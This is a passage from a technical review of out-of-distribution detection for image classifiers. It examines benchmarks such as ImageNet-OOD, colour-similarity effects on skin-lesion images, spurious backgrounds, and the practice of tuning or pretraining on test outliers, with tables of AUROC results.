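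To estimate how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labeled ID and OOD features from four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. They treat the errors of this "oracle", which has OOD labels that ordinary detectors lack, as irreducible for any feature-based detector. That goes too far, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that another detector finds. For example, if ID data follow N(0, 1) and OOD data follow an equal mixture of N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1), every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, whereas |x| has 0.967.

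Their second experiment supports the argument more strongly. They kept only 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions of the features, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC on each OOD set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points out of 100 on average, so the features often contained a difference that the detector didn't use. But the best directions for one OOD set were often poor for another. With a small transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and the iNaturalist plants. A user without OOD data wouldn't know which directions to keep.

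Li and colleagues examined both kinds of disagreement for confidence-based detectors. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier may reasonably spread its confidence across several labels even though the image is ID. Detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about images from the "striped" category of Textures, which no ImageNet label fits, and detection of these images was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the softmax baseline had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

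A test on text is harder to interpret. The classifier, BART, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was trained on text from a wide range of genres and was 96.3% accurate on new examples. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, four confidence scores had FPR95 values of 95% to 96%, no better than random scores. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and accepting an input that the classifier can label correctly isn't necessarily a mistake. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, the paper reports FPR95 above 92% in its text but 83% to 88% in its table.

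Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Outlier exposure.** A CIFAR-10 network trained with extra outliers detected most OOD sets better, but not MNIST. Its accuracy on familiar classes in altered or re-collected images fell by more than 10%.
- **An extra class for unfamiliar objects.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.
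- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** This shrinks as the network sees more ID data, even though OOD inputs don't become rarer. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse with more training images. The experiment varied only the last layer, however. In some other models, such as Gaussian processes, uncertainty can remain high far from the training data however much ID data there is.
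- **Larger networks.** These did better. The softmax baseline's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network. Even with the latter, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best detector was worse than the oracle.

Some of the gain from scale may come from exposure to the test material during pretraining. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on that collection, while their ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

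These experiments show that distance and confidence are proxies for being OOD, but a proxy can still be useful if it correlates with being OOD. At an FPR95 of 66.5%, the softmax baseline catches 33.5% of OOD images while flagging 5% of ID images, whereas random scores would catch only 5% of OOD images at the same ID rate.

Li and colleagues recommend instead estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This probability depends on the likelihood ratio, and so on the unknown q. Any replacement for today's detectors would therefore need its own assumption about the OOD inputs. The objection is strongest against claims that a detector recognises OOD inputs in general, and weaker against a detector tested on the kinds of input it will receive.

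Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier are more optimistic about proxies. They attribute the Mahalanobis detector's failures on ImageNet to the geometry of the raw features, because normalising the features largely resolved the failures. In their experiments, the similarity between two networks' features correlated with the similarity between their detector rankings (0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training method). This suggests a user can sometimes match the proxy to the network.

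A better-matched proxy can still miss most near relatives of the known classes. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found with any supervised classifier was 64.4%, using the relative version of Mahalanobis++.

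## Experiments that change one property of the input

When a benchmark pairs two datasets, the objects, style, resolution and background all change together, so a high score can't show which change the detector responded to. Suppose two detectors give these (invented) anomaly scores:

| Image | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0 | 0 |
| Sketch of a dog | 2 | 0 |
| Photograph of a harbour | 0 | 2 |
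| Sketch of a harbour | 2 | 2 |

If detector A responds only to style and detector B only to content, both have an AUROC of 1 when photographs of dogs are ID and sketches of harbours are OOD. An OOD set that differs from the ID set in only one property can distinguish the two detectors. With photographs of harbours as the OOD set, for example, A's AUROC drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 1.

Anirudh and Thiagarajan changed one property of the input by resizing the same photographs in four ways. Other studies have varied the object, the colour of an unfamiliar item in the picture, or how strongly the background predicts the label.

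### New objects from the same source

*ImageNet-OOD* tries to change the object and leave everything else alone. Its 31,807 images, in 637 classes, all come from ImageNet-21k, which followed the same collection procedure as ImageNet-1k. The difficulty was to leave out every class that overlaps with the ID classes, and the researchers did this in four steps:

- They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and all broader and narrower categories that WordNet links to them. "Frozen dessert" went because it includes ice cream.
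- They removed all living things, because WordNet's links between them are unreliable. "Herbivore" includes cattle, for instance, but WordNet doesn't connect the two.
- They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as variants of a known class. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and for that network a cat is just another animal.
- They spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, to avoid pairs such as viola and violin, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

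The resulting test set contains objects such as capacitors and fried eggs but no animals or plants, so it can't measure whether a detector distinguishes a tayra from a weasel.

The researchers ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs and three sets of altered pictures of ImageNet classes: corrupted photographs, artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and sketches. The table gives average AUROC. In the last three columns, the altered pictures are ID and the photographs of new objects are OOD.

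| Detector | Photographs / OpenImage-O | Photographs / ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted / ImageNet-OOD | Renditions / ImageNet-OOD | Sketches / ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.554 | 0.363 | 0.380 |
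| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.418 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

On OpenImage-O, whose images come from another collection, ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it trails the baseline by 0.3 points, and the best detector leads by less than one point. Covariate shift in OpenImage-O is the most obvious explanation for the newer detectors' larger gains there, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two OOD sets also contain different objects.

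With renditions or sketches as ID data, every detector scores below chance. The nearest-neighbour detector's score of 0.263 means that it rated the sketch of a familiar class as more unusual than the photograph of a new object in 74% of pairs. The softmax baseline has the best score in each of the last three columns.

### Whether style matters more than content

*ImageNet-OOD* concludes that modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that they hardly improve on the baseline at detecting semantic shift. The table supports the claim about the baseline for these networks. The claim that detectors respond more to covariate shift needs more evidence, because a sketch may be a bigger change to the input than a new object.

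To allow for this, the researchers measured how far each picture lay from its nearest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a network trained without labels on a different collection. They divided the renditions and the new objects by distance into 100 groups each. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still detected renditions better than new objects. The result depends on the network used to measure distance, since another network might place cartoons farther from photographs.

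They also enlarged a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and the photograph's softmax score was still more normal than those of 95.3% of the new objects. Its ReAct score was more normal than those of only 61.4%, down from over 99% before the enlargement. The test changes only one property, but it uses one example chosen to illustrate the point.

A further check ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class. The detectors flagged blurred photographs as unusual, and rated noisy photographs and artistic renditions as more normal than ordinary ones. The researchers count this as a failed sanity check. But a random network still responds to contrast and texture, so the result has the same limit as a trivial detector's success and doesn't show what a detector on a trained network relies on. The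 most useful result is that the detectors performed close to chance on the new objects in ImageNet-OOD, which therefore lack the cues that the random networks picked up in blurred pictures.

Later tests on newer networks also found strong effects of covariate shift. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) compared ten detectors on two transformers, first with ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID data and then with corrupted, re-collected and artistic versions added. Average AUROC over five OOD sets fell by 10 to 27 points for every detector on both transformers. The comparison omits the softmax baseline, so it can't confirm that newer detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than it is.

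### Red ink and black ink

Some covariate shifts are hard to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied unfamiliar items in otherwise ordinary images, such as a pen mark on a patient's skin. It found that detectors usually do better when the item is similar in colour to the part of the image that the classifier relies on.

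The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later research found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it looks like what they are watching.

The main tests used photographs of skin lesions. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. The OOD photographs contained ink marks or charts. To decide which items resembled a lesion, they measured the distance between the item's average colour (R, G, B) and the average colour of lesions:

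```
d = √( (R − 176)² + (G − 116)² + (B − 77)² )
```

A chart counted as similar if its distance d was below 90. Red (d = 81), orange and yellow charts were similar, while blue, green, grey and black (d = 124) charts were dissimilar. Among the inks, red was similar, and green, purple and black were dissimilar.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors in 3,795 settings, training each classifier 25 times. With ResNet-18 networks, AUROC was higher on average for similar items than for dissimilar ones. The average gap was 7.1 points for the 17 feature-based detectors, 1.5 for the 13 based on the classifier's output or last features, 6.5 for the five that change how the classifier trains, and 6.8 for the five that use a separate model. Only one detector, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image, showed no drop in any of the three skin tests.

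The published results for each detector make it possible to split the first two averages by type of item:

| AUROC gap, in points | Feature-based | Confidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Colour charts | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Recoloured charts | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The difference between the two families comes entirely from ink. Their gaps on charts are almost the same, although feature-based detectors have less room to vary there because many detect charts nearly perfectly.

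This matters because the collection has only 22 photographs with red ink alone. For an AUROC of about 0.8 on 22 OOD images, the standard error can be as large as:

```
√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 22 ) ≈ 0.085
```

Anthony and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 in a million for the difference between red and green ink with the Mahalanobis detector. But the sample in this test is the 25 trained networks, so the result shows that the difference recurs when the network is retrained, not that it would recur with another 22 photographs. Repeating the test on other architectures has the same limit, because the red-ink photographs are the same ones. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.795 on red ink and 0.694 on the other colours.

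A detector can have a small gap and still detect poorly. On the same transformer, the softmax baseline scored 0.692 on red ink and 0.691 on the rest. The nearest-neighbour detector had a gap of 12 points, but its lower score, 0.703, was above both of the baseline's scores.

### Recolouring the charts and darkening the hearts

The photographs with red charts might differ from those with blue charts in other ways that explain the gap. To test this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts but kept their texture. They made the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave all the others the average colour of a lesion, so each chart switched groups. All 30 post-hoc detectors then had a higher AUROC on the lesion-coloured charts than on the black ones, so the gap depended on the charts' colour and not on the original photographs.

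Editing an image can itself affect detection. One feature-based detector had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the original charts of both groups but below 0.70 on both recoloured groups. Comparing the two recoloured groups is therefore more reliable than comparing a chart with its edited copy. However, this comparison involves only two colours. Black had been the hardest colour to detect on real charts, so it might be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to lesions.

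Anthony and colleagues tested how changing a classifier's training images affects out-of-distribution detection. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They used ordinary images for one set of networks and, for another, copies in which they had reduced the heart's brightness to a third. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. For networks trained on ordinary images, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For networks trained on darkened hearts, it was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

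The reversal is the best evidence for the effect, because a colour that was simply hard to see would have been hard to see in both cases. The experiment covers one detector and artificial squares, and the effect is modest.

Tests on photographs of metal nuts add little evidence. Only eight nuts have blue ink and eight have black, and the two inks are almost equally far from the metal's colour, at distances of 41 and 45. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* also labels blue as the similar colour in one table and black in another.

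The choice of layer matters too. At some layers of ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis detector picked out red ink no more easily than purple or black ink. For each type of item, Anthony and colleagues reported each detector's results at the setting that worked best, but a user couldn't choose settings that way.

### Why colour might have this effect

The proposed explanation relies on the fact that the Mahalanobis detector gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues measured how well each principal direction of the features separated similar from dissimilar items. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47). A large change of colour might therefore add little to the anomaly score.

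This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the variance is 100 in the colour direction and 1 in a texture direction, and a black mark shifts the features by 10 along the first:

```
Black mark:   10²/100         = 1
Red mark:      2²/100 + 3²/1  = 9.04
```

The red mark scores higher only because it also shifts the features by 3 in the texture direction. Without that shift it would score 0.04, less than the black mark. So the explanation also requires similar items to cause larger shifts in low-variance directions, perhaps because the network responds more strongly to anything lesion-coloured. The correlation doesn't test whether similar items cause these larger shifts. The nearest-neighbour detector, which doesn't divide by variance, also shows a large gap on ink.

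Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to randomly change brightness, contrast and saturation during training, which raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC on both kinds of ink but widened the gap for another feature-based detector. The stronger version of these changes also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

The other remedy removes the five directions most sensitive to colour. If the columns of U are those directions, it replaces a feature vector F by:

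```
F⊥ = (I − U Uᵀ) F
```

They chose the directions using colour charts and then tested on ink, so the remedy had to generalise from one kind of item to another. It narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors but not all. It also requires OOD images with colour labels, which a user may not have.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

A classifier can also rely on something outside the object. If most city cars in the training data appear on city streets, the street alone may be enough for a confident answer. Suppose a classifier's logit for "city car" exceeds its logit for "country car" by 3 for a city street and by 1 for the car itself, with the signs reversed for country scenes and cars:

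| Image | Status | Difference between logits | Softmax anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City car on a city street | ID | 4 | 0.02 |
| City car on a country road | ID | −2 | 0.12 |
| City street without a car | OOD | 3 | 0.05 |

The detector scores the empty street as more unusual than a car in its usual setting but less unusual than a car in the wrong setting. If city cars are the ID data and the empty street is the OOD input, the AUROC equals the fraction of city cars shown on city streets. If that fraction were a quarter, the AUROC would be 0.25.

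*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) collects five tests in which OOD images share such misleading cues with the ID data. It compares 11 post-hoc detectors with the paper's own, SPROD, using a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC for four of the 12 detectors.

| Test and task | OOD images | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
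|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Backgrounds without a bird | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| CelebA: hair colour | Bald men | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| UrbanCars: type of car | Scenes without a car | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| Animals MetaCoCo: 24 kinds of animal | Two other kinds, similar backgrounds | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| Spurious ImageNet: 100 classes | Misleading cues, such as a bird feeder, without the object | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

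The softmax baseline scores below chance on two of the three two-class tests, as the example would suggest. With more classes, distance-based detectors lose their advantage. On Spurious ImageNet, the baseline beats both the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors.

SPROD represents each class by several average feature vectors instead of one. It first assigns every training image to the nearest class average. Images assigned to the wrong class probably share a misleading cue with it, so SPROD puts them in separate groups. It then reassigns the images of each class to the closest group and recomputes the averages. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest group average. A car on an unusual background can then be close to the average of a separate group within the car class.

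Across the five tests, SPROD averaged an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for the nearest-neighbour detector. Some of SPROD's leads were tiny, such as 0.1 points over the best rival on Spurious ImageNet. On CelebA, it still had an FPR95 of 93.7%.

The five tests alone don't isolate the effect of the background, because their objects and tasks also differ. Zohrabi and colleagues came close to isolating it by raising the share of training birds on their class's usual background from 50% to 90%. Detection generally got worse as the share rose, especially for detectors based on the classifier's output. In another experiment, they kept SPROD's features and group averages but passed the distances through a softmax before scoring. This made detection much worse on the two-class tests and only somewhat worse on the others, which suggests the softmax itself is part of the problem.

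### Unusual combinations of objects

Dai and colleagues blame a broader tendency, simplicity bias, in which a network relies on the easiest cue and ignores the rest of the scene. They illustrate it with a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. An ordinary classifier based its answer on the dog, with a confidence of 52.9%. Their method, OCO, lowered the confidence to 20.8%.

OCO splits an image's features into six parts, called slots, and classifies each one separately. It records which combinations of labels occur in the training images. A test image then falls into one of three groups, each with its own confidence score: all slots get the same label, the labels differ but their combination occurred in training, or the combination is new. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, 54.9% of ID images had differing labels in a combination seen in training, while 67.9% of the iNaturalist plant images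 had a new combination. The labels don't always match objects in the image, and for one picture of a dog they included "slug" and "stick insect".

With ImageNet-1k as ID data, OCO averaged an AUROC of 0.860 over five OOD sets with one transformer, compared with 0.839 for the best of nine other detectors. With DINOv2, the averages were 0.878 and 0.870. An ablation on the smaller subset suggests where the gain comes from:

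| Extra training loss | Co-occurrence score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.908 |
| No | Yes | 0.894 |
| Yes | No | 0.928 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.937 |

The extra loss, which makes the slots reconstruct the image's features, accounts for 2.0 of the 2.9 points gained. The co-occurrence score accounts for the other 0.9, but it makes detection worse when used without the extra loss.

None of this measures simplicity bias directly. A direct test would keep the dog and replace the shark with something that often appears beside dogs. The illustration is also an odd case of OOD detection, because a picture containing a dog is not OOD for a classifier with a dog class, whatever else is in it.

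### How far the four designs isolate a cause

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet-OOD* | The object | Source of the images | No living things; new objects may also look different in other ways |
| Anthony and colleagues | Colour of an item, brightness of the heart | Texture of the item, added squares | Few red-ink images; recolouring used two colours |
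| Zohrabi and colleagues | How often label and background match in training | Task and type of OOD image | The controlled test covers one dataset |
| Dai and colleagues | The detector and its training | Test images | No test with and without the unusual object |

The X-ray experiment supports the strongest causal claim, because Anthony and colleagues changed both the supposed cause and the test item and saw the pattern reverse. Dai and colleagues provide the weakest causal evidence, since a new method can score better for many reasons.

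A detector can be too sensitive to one kind of covariate shift and miss another. For example, it can flag a sketch of a dog but overlook black ink on a photograph of skin. *ImageNet-OOD* can therefore be right that detectors are too sensitive to covariate shift, and Anthony and colleagues can be right to worry that detectors miss it. A single figure for "sensitivity to covariate shift" would hide this difference.

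A detector's rank does not carry over from one changed property to another. The nearest-neighbour detector was the worst of nine on ImageNet-OOD and the best of the 11 established detectors on Waterbirds. The OOD images in Waterbirds contain no bird, which may change the features much more than swapping one object for another.

### Whether a detector should flag covariate shift

The two studies also differ in what they count as an error. In the main test of *ImageNet-OOD*, a sketch of a dog is ID, so flagging it is an error. Anthony and colleagues treat a lesion marked with ink as OOD and count flagging it as a success, even though the lesion still belongs to one of the classes, benign or malignant.

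Some researchers hold that a classifier should learn to handle every covariate shift and that detectors should look only for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* responds in its supplement that some shifts make the task itself impossible. For example, ink can cover the part of a lesion that a diagnosis depends on. Any correct answer from the classifier would then be a coincidence, and a doctor shouldn't rely on it. The supplement accepts that shifts range from harmless to disabling and that nobody has defined the boundary.

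Accuracy only partly settles whether a detector should flag these inputs. The enlarged ostrich was still classified correctly, so an alarm would only have withheld a correct prediction. Purple ink lowered the accuracy of the lesion classifiers by 20 points, which means about 20 more errors than usual in 100 such photographs. An alarm on all 100 would prevent those errors but also withhold every correct answer. The argument about coincidence is harder to settle, because lucky and justified answers both count as correct when predictions are only compared with labels.

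A user who wants to prevent errors could count both misclassified images and new classes as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* also reports results under this definition, and the softmax baseline beat the other eight detectors in every comparison. With ordinary photographs as the familiar images, the largest logit was slightly better than the baseline at finding new objects (0.805 against 0.798), but worse when misclassified images also counted as OOD (0.841 against 0.869). The two detectors ranked the new objects almost identically. The largest logit gained its small lead by rating misclassified photographs as more normal, which lowers its score when those photographs count as OOD.

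If the goal is instead to find new classes to add to a dataset, a flagged sketch of a dog wastes an annotator's time whether or not the classifier labelled it correctly. The rule for which sketches count as ID can matter more than the choice of detector. On the same sketches and photographs of new objects, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0.464 if every sketch counts as ID, and 0.768 if only the correctly labelled ones do.

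## Detectors given information that deployment would withhold

A detector's score also depends on what its developers knew about the OOD test images. Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet, with CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Its AUROC was 0.984 when they used SVHN images to choose its settings and 0.844 when they did not. A user who can't tune the detector on the kind of OOD images it will meet in deployment should expect an AUROC closer to the lower figure.

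Information about the OOD data can enter through a detector's settings, extra training images, pretraining, or how a tester groups inputs into batches. Using it is sometimes reasonable, because some users have examples of what they want to flag. The score then applies to a detector that has this information, and readers need to be told so.

### Settings tuned on the test outliers

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on held-out images from each OOD test set. They tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel change, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. The tuning and test images did not overlap, but they came from the same source.

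The Mahalanobis detector used more of this information. In its full form, it measures a distance d_l at several layers of the network and adds the distances up with a weight for each layer:

```
s(x) = Σ_l α_l · d_l(x)
```

Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on labelled images from both the ID and OOD datasets, so the last step is a small classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart. They also tried tuning with adversarial versions of ID images in place of OOD images. The table gives AUROC for four of their pairings with the ResNet.

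| ID / OOD | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on stand-ins | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.865 | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.758 | 0.856 | 0.819 | 0.982 | 0.823 |

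When tuned on the stand-ins, ODIN did worse on SVHN than the softmax baseline, which has nothing to tune. Lee and colleagues say that their detector, tuned on stand-ins, beats even ODIN tuned on real OOD images, but this is true of only one of the four pairings in the table.

### Three datasets instead of two

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a protocol that keeps the tuning outliers and the test outliers apart:

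```
1. Train the model on dataset A, which is ID.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings that best separate A from dataset B.
3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new images of A from dataset C.
```

They repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets, 308 in all, and averaged the results. Both groups count equally in step 3, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

The clearest example was an ordinary classifier trained to tell A from B. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy at telling A from C averaged only 68%. If it still accepted nearly all images from A, it must have detected only about 36% of the images from C. Detectors with more adjustable parts generally lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

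These accuracies aren't comparable with AUROC, because they also depend on whether the threshold transfers. Suppose images from A score between 0 and 1, those from B between 9 and 10, and those from C between 3 and 4. A threshold of 5 separates A from B perfectly but misses every image from C. Accuracy on an even mix of A and C is then 50%, although AUROC is 1. A detector in use needs a threshold, so it makes sense to test whether the threshold transfers, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much worse the rankings became.

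Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, repeated the protocol with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The table compares the AUROC of detectors tuned on SVHN with the average AUROC of the same detectors tuned on other OOD sets. All detectors are tested on SVHN.

| Network and ID data | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned on SVHN | ODIN, tuned on others | Mahalanobis, tuned on SVHN | Mahalanobis, tuned on others |
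|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.774 | 0.916 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.689 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.935 | 0.831 | 0.980 | 0.867 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.993 | 0.986 |

The "others" columns rely on a correction to the supplement, which describes each row of its results as the set used for tuning. The rows must be the test sets, because the baseline's scores there match its scores in direct tests on the same sets.

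On the DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector went from far above the baseline to below it, with an average AUROC of 0.689 and a standard deviation of 0.297. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, a spread this wide requires at least one result of about 0.41 or lower, so with at least one tuning set the detector did worse than chance on house numbers. On the Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10, the same detector lost less than a point.

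Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant for ODIN, but here it lowered its score by 3 to 11 points. Techapanurak and colleagues also found that no tuning set was best in every case. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the Mahalanobis detector was best at detecting resized TinyImageNet images when tuned on sets such as iSUN and Gaussian noise, and best at detecting Fashion-MNIST when tuned on MNIST or NotMNIST.

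Their own detector avoids the problem by having no settings to tune after training. It uses the angle between an image's features and the weights of each class, and its AUROC on SVHN was 0.969 with the DenseNet. But its design still required choices, such as exempting the last layer from a penalty on large weights, and the paper supports these with results on resized TinyImageNet, one of its test sets. Test outliers can therefore still raise the score of a detector that has no settings to tune.

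Zhang and colleagues describe tuning or training on test outliers as pervasive. Their platform reserves OOD images for tuning from classes that don't appear in the test, but these images can still come from the same source as the test images and share its identifying features.

Tuning a detector on real outliers is reasonable if the user expects more outliers of the same kind, as a factory might with a known type of defect. Anyone else can interpret the score only if the report names the tuning images, gives the number of settings tried, and includes a test on outliers from another source.

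### Training on outliers

Outlier Exposure uses OOD images to train the network itself. Its loss has a second term for the extra outliers:

```
loss = CE( f(x), y ) + α · CE( f(x′), uniform )
```

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. The input x is an ID image with label y, and x′ is an outlier, whose target probabilities are uniform. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

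The gain depends on which outliers the network later receives. In the earlier example with normal distributions, a detector trained on outliers from N(3, 1) would learn x as its score, which would almost always rank outliers from N(−3, 1) as less anomalous than in-distribution inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on three ID datasets, the largest with 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives average AUROC for the softmax baseline and for Outlier Exposure.

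| ID data | Near-OOD, baseline | Near-OOD, Outlier Exposure | Far-OOD, baseline | Far-OOD, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

With CIFAR-100 as ID, Outlier Exposure scored seven points higher on the near-OOD sets than every method trained without outliers. On the far-OOD sets, it scored seven points lower than the best of those methods, which trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the resemblance between the training outliers and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. The training and test outliers shared no classes, so keeping the classes separate isn't enough to make the test outliers unfamiliar to the detector.

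Training on outliers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Two of the three other methods that did so scored below the softmax baseline on the same near-OOD sets.

Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images by less than half a percentage point. Li and colleagues found a much larger loss on altered or re-collected images, so testing only on ordinary in-distribution images misses most of the loss.

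Developers of a food app that has collected thousands of rejected selfies have good reason to train on them. They should then report results separately for OOD sets that resemble the training outliers and for those that don't. They should also give competing detectors the same outliers, since otherwise a new method may seem better only because it had more data. The plain classifier that Shafaei and colleagues trained on A and B is a useful control because it shows how well a detector can perform using the outliers alone.

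### Pretraining on the unseen classes

Many networks are pretrained on a large general dataset before they are trained on the ID data. If that dataset includes the classes later treated as OOD, those classes are new only to the final classifier.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. The two datasets share a style but no classes, and the best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 0.85. Fort and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100.

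| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Softmax baseline, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| Transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |
| Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Transformer | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| Transformer with a ResNet front end | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |

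The jump from 0.85 to 0.96 was a large advance for this pairing at the time. But ImageNet-21k almost certainly includes airplanes, dogs, ships and the other CIFAR-10 classes. Even the 30-class ImageNet subset that Tack and colleagues used had some overlap with CIFAR-10.

Pretraining on these classes wasn't enough for a high score, since the smaller ResNet was pretrained on the same collection and did worse than the earlier record. Fine-tuning also seems to have mattered, because Ren and colleagues saw a large gain from it with a similar transformer.

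Labels in pretraining may have helped detection. The transformer pretrained with labels scored four points higher with the Mahalanobis detector than the one pretrained without them, and over seven points higher with the softmax baseline, although the two had almost the same accuracy. They also differed in training method, so labels may not account for the whole gap.

None of these comparisons shows how much of the gain came from having seen the OOD classes and how much from better features in general. Separating the two would require repeating the test with the CIFAR-10 classes removed from the pretraining data. The best available hint that seeing the classes mattered comes from Li and colleagues, who found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, though better features in general should have raised it too.

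### A few labelled outliers, or only their names

Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the pretrained features, using the 100 ID classes and a few labelled images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its anomaly score is the total probability of the OOD classes:

```
s(x) = Σ p(c|x)      over the ten OOD classes
```

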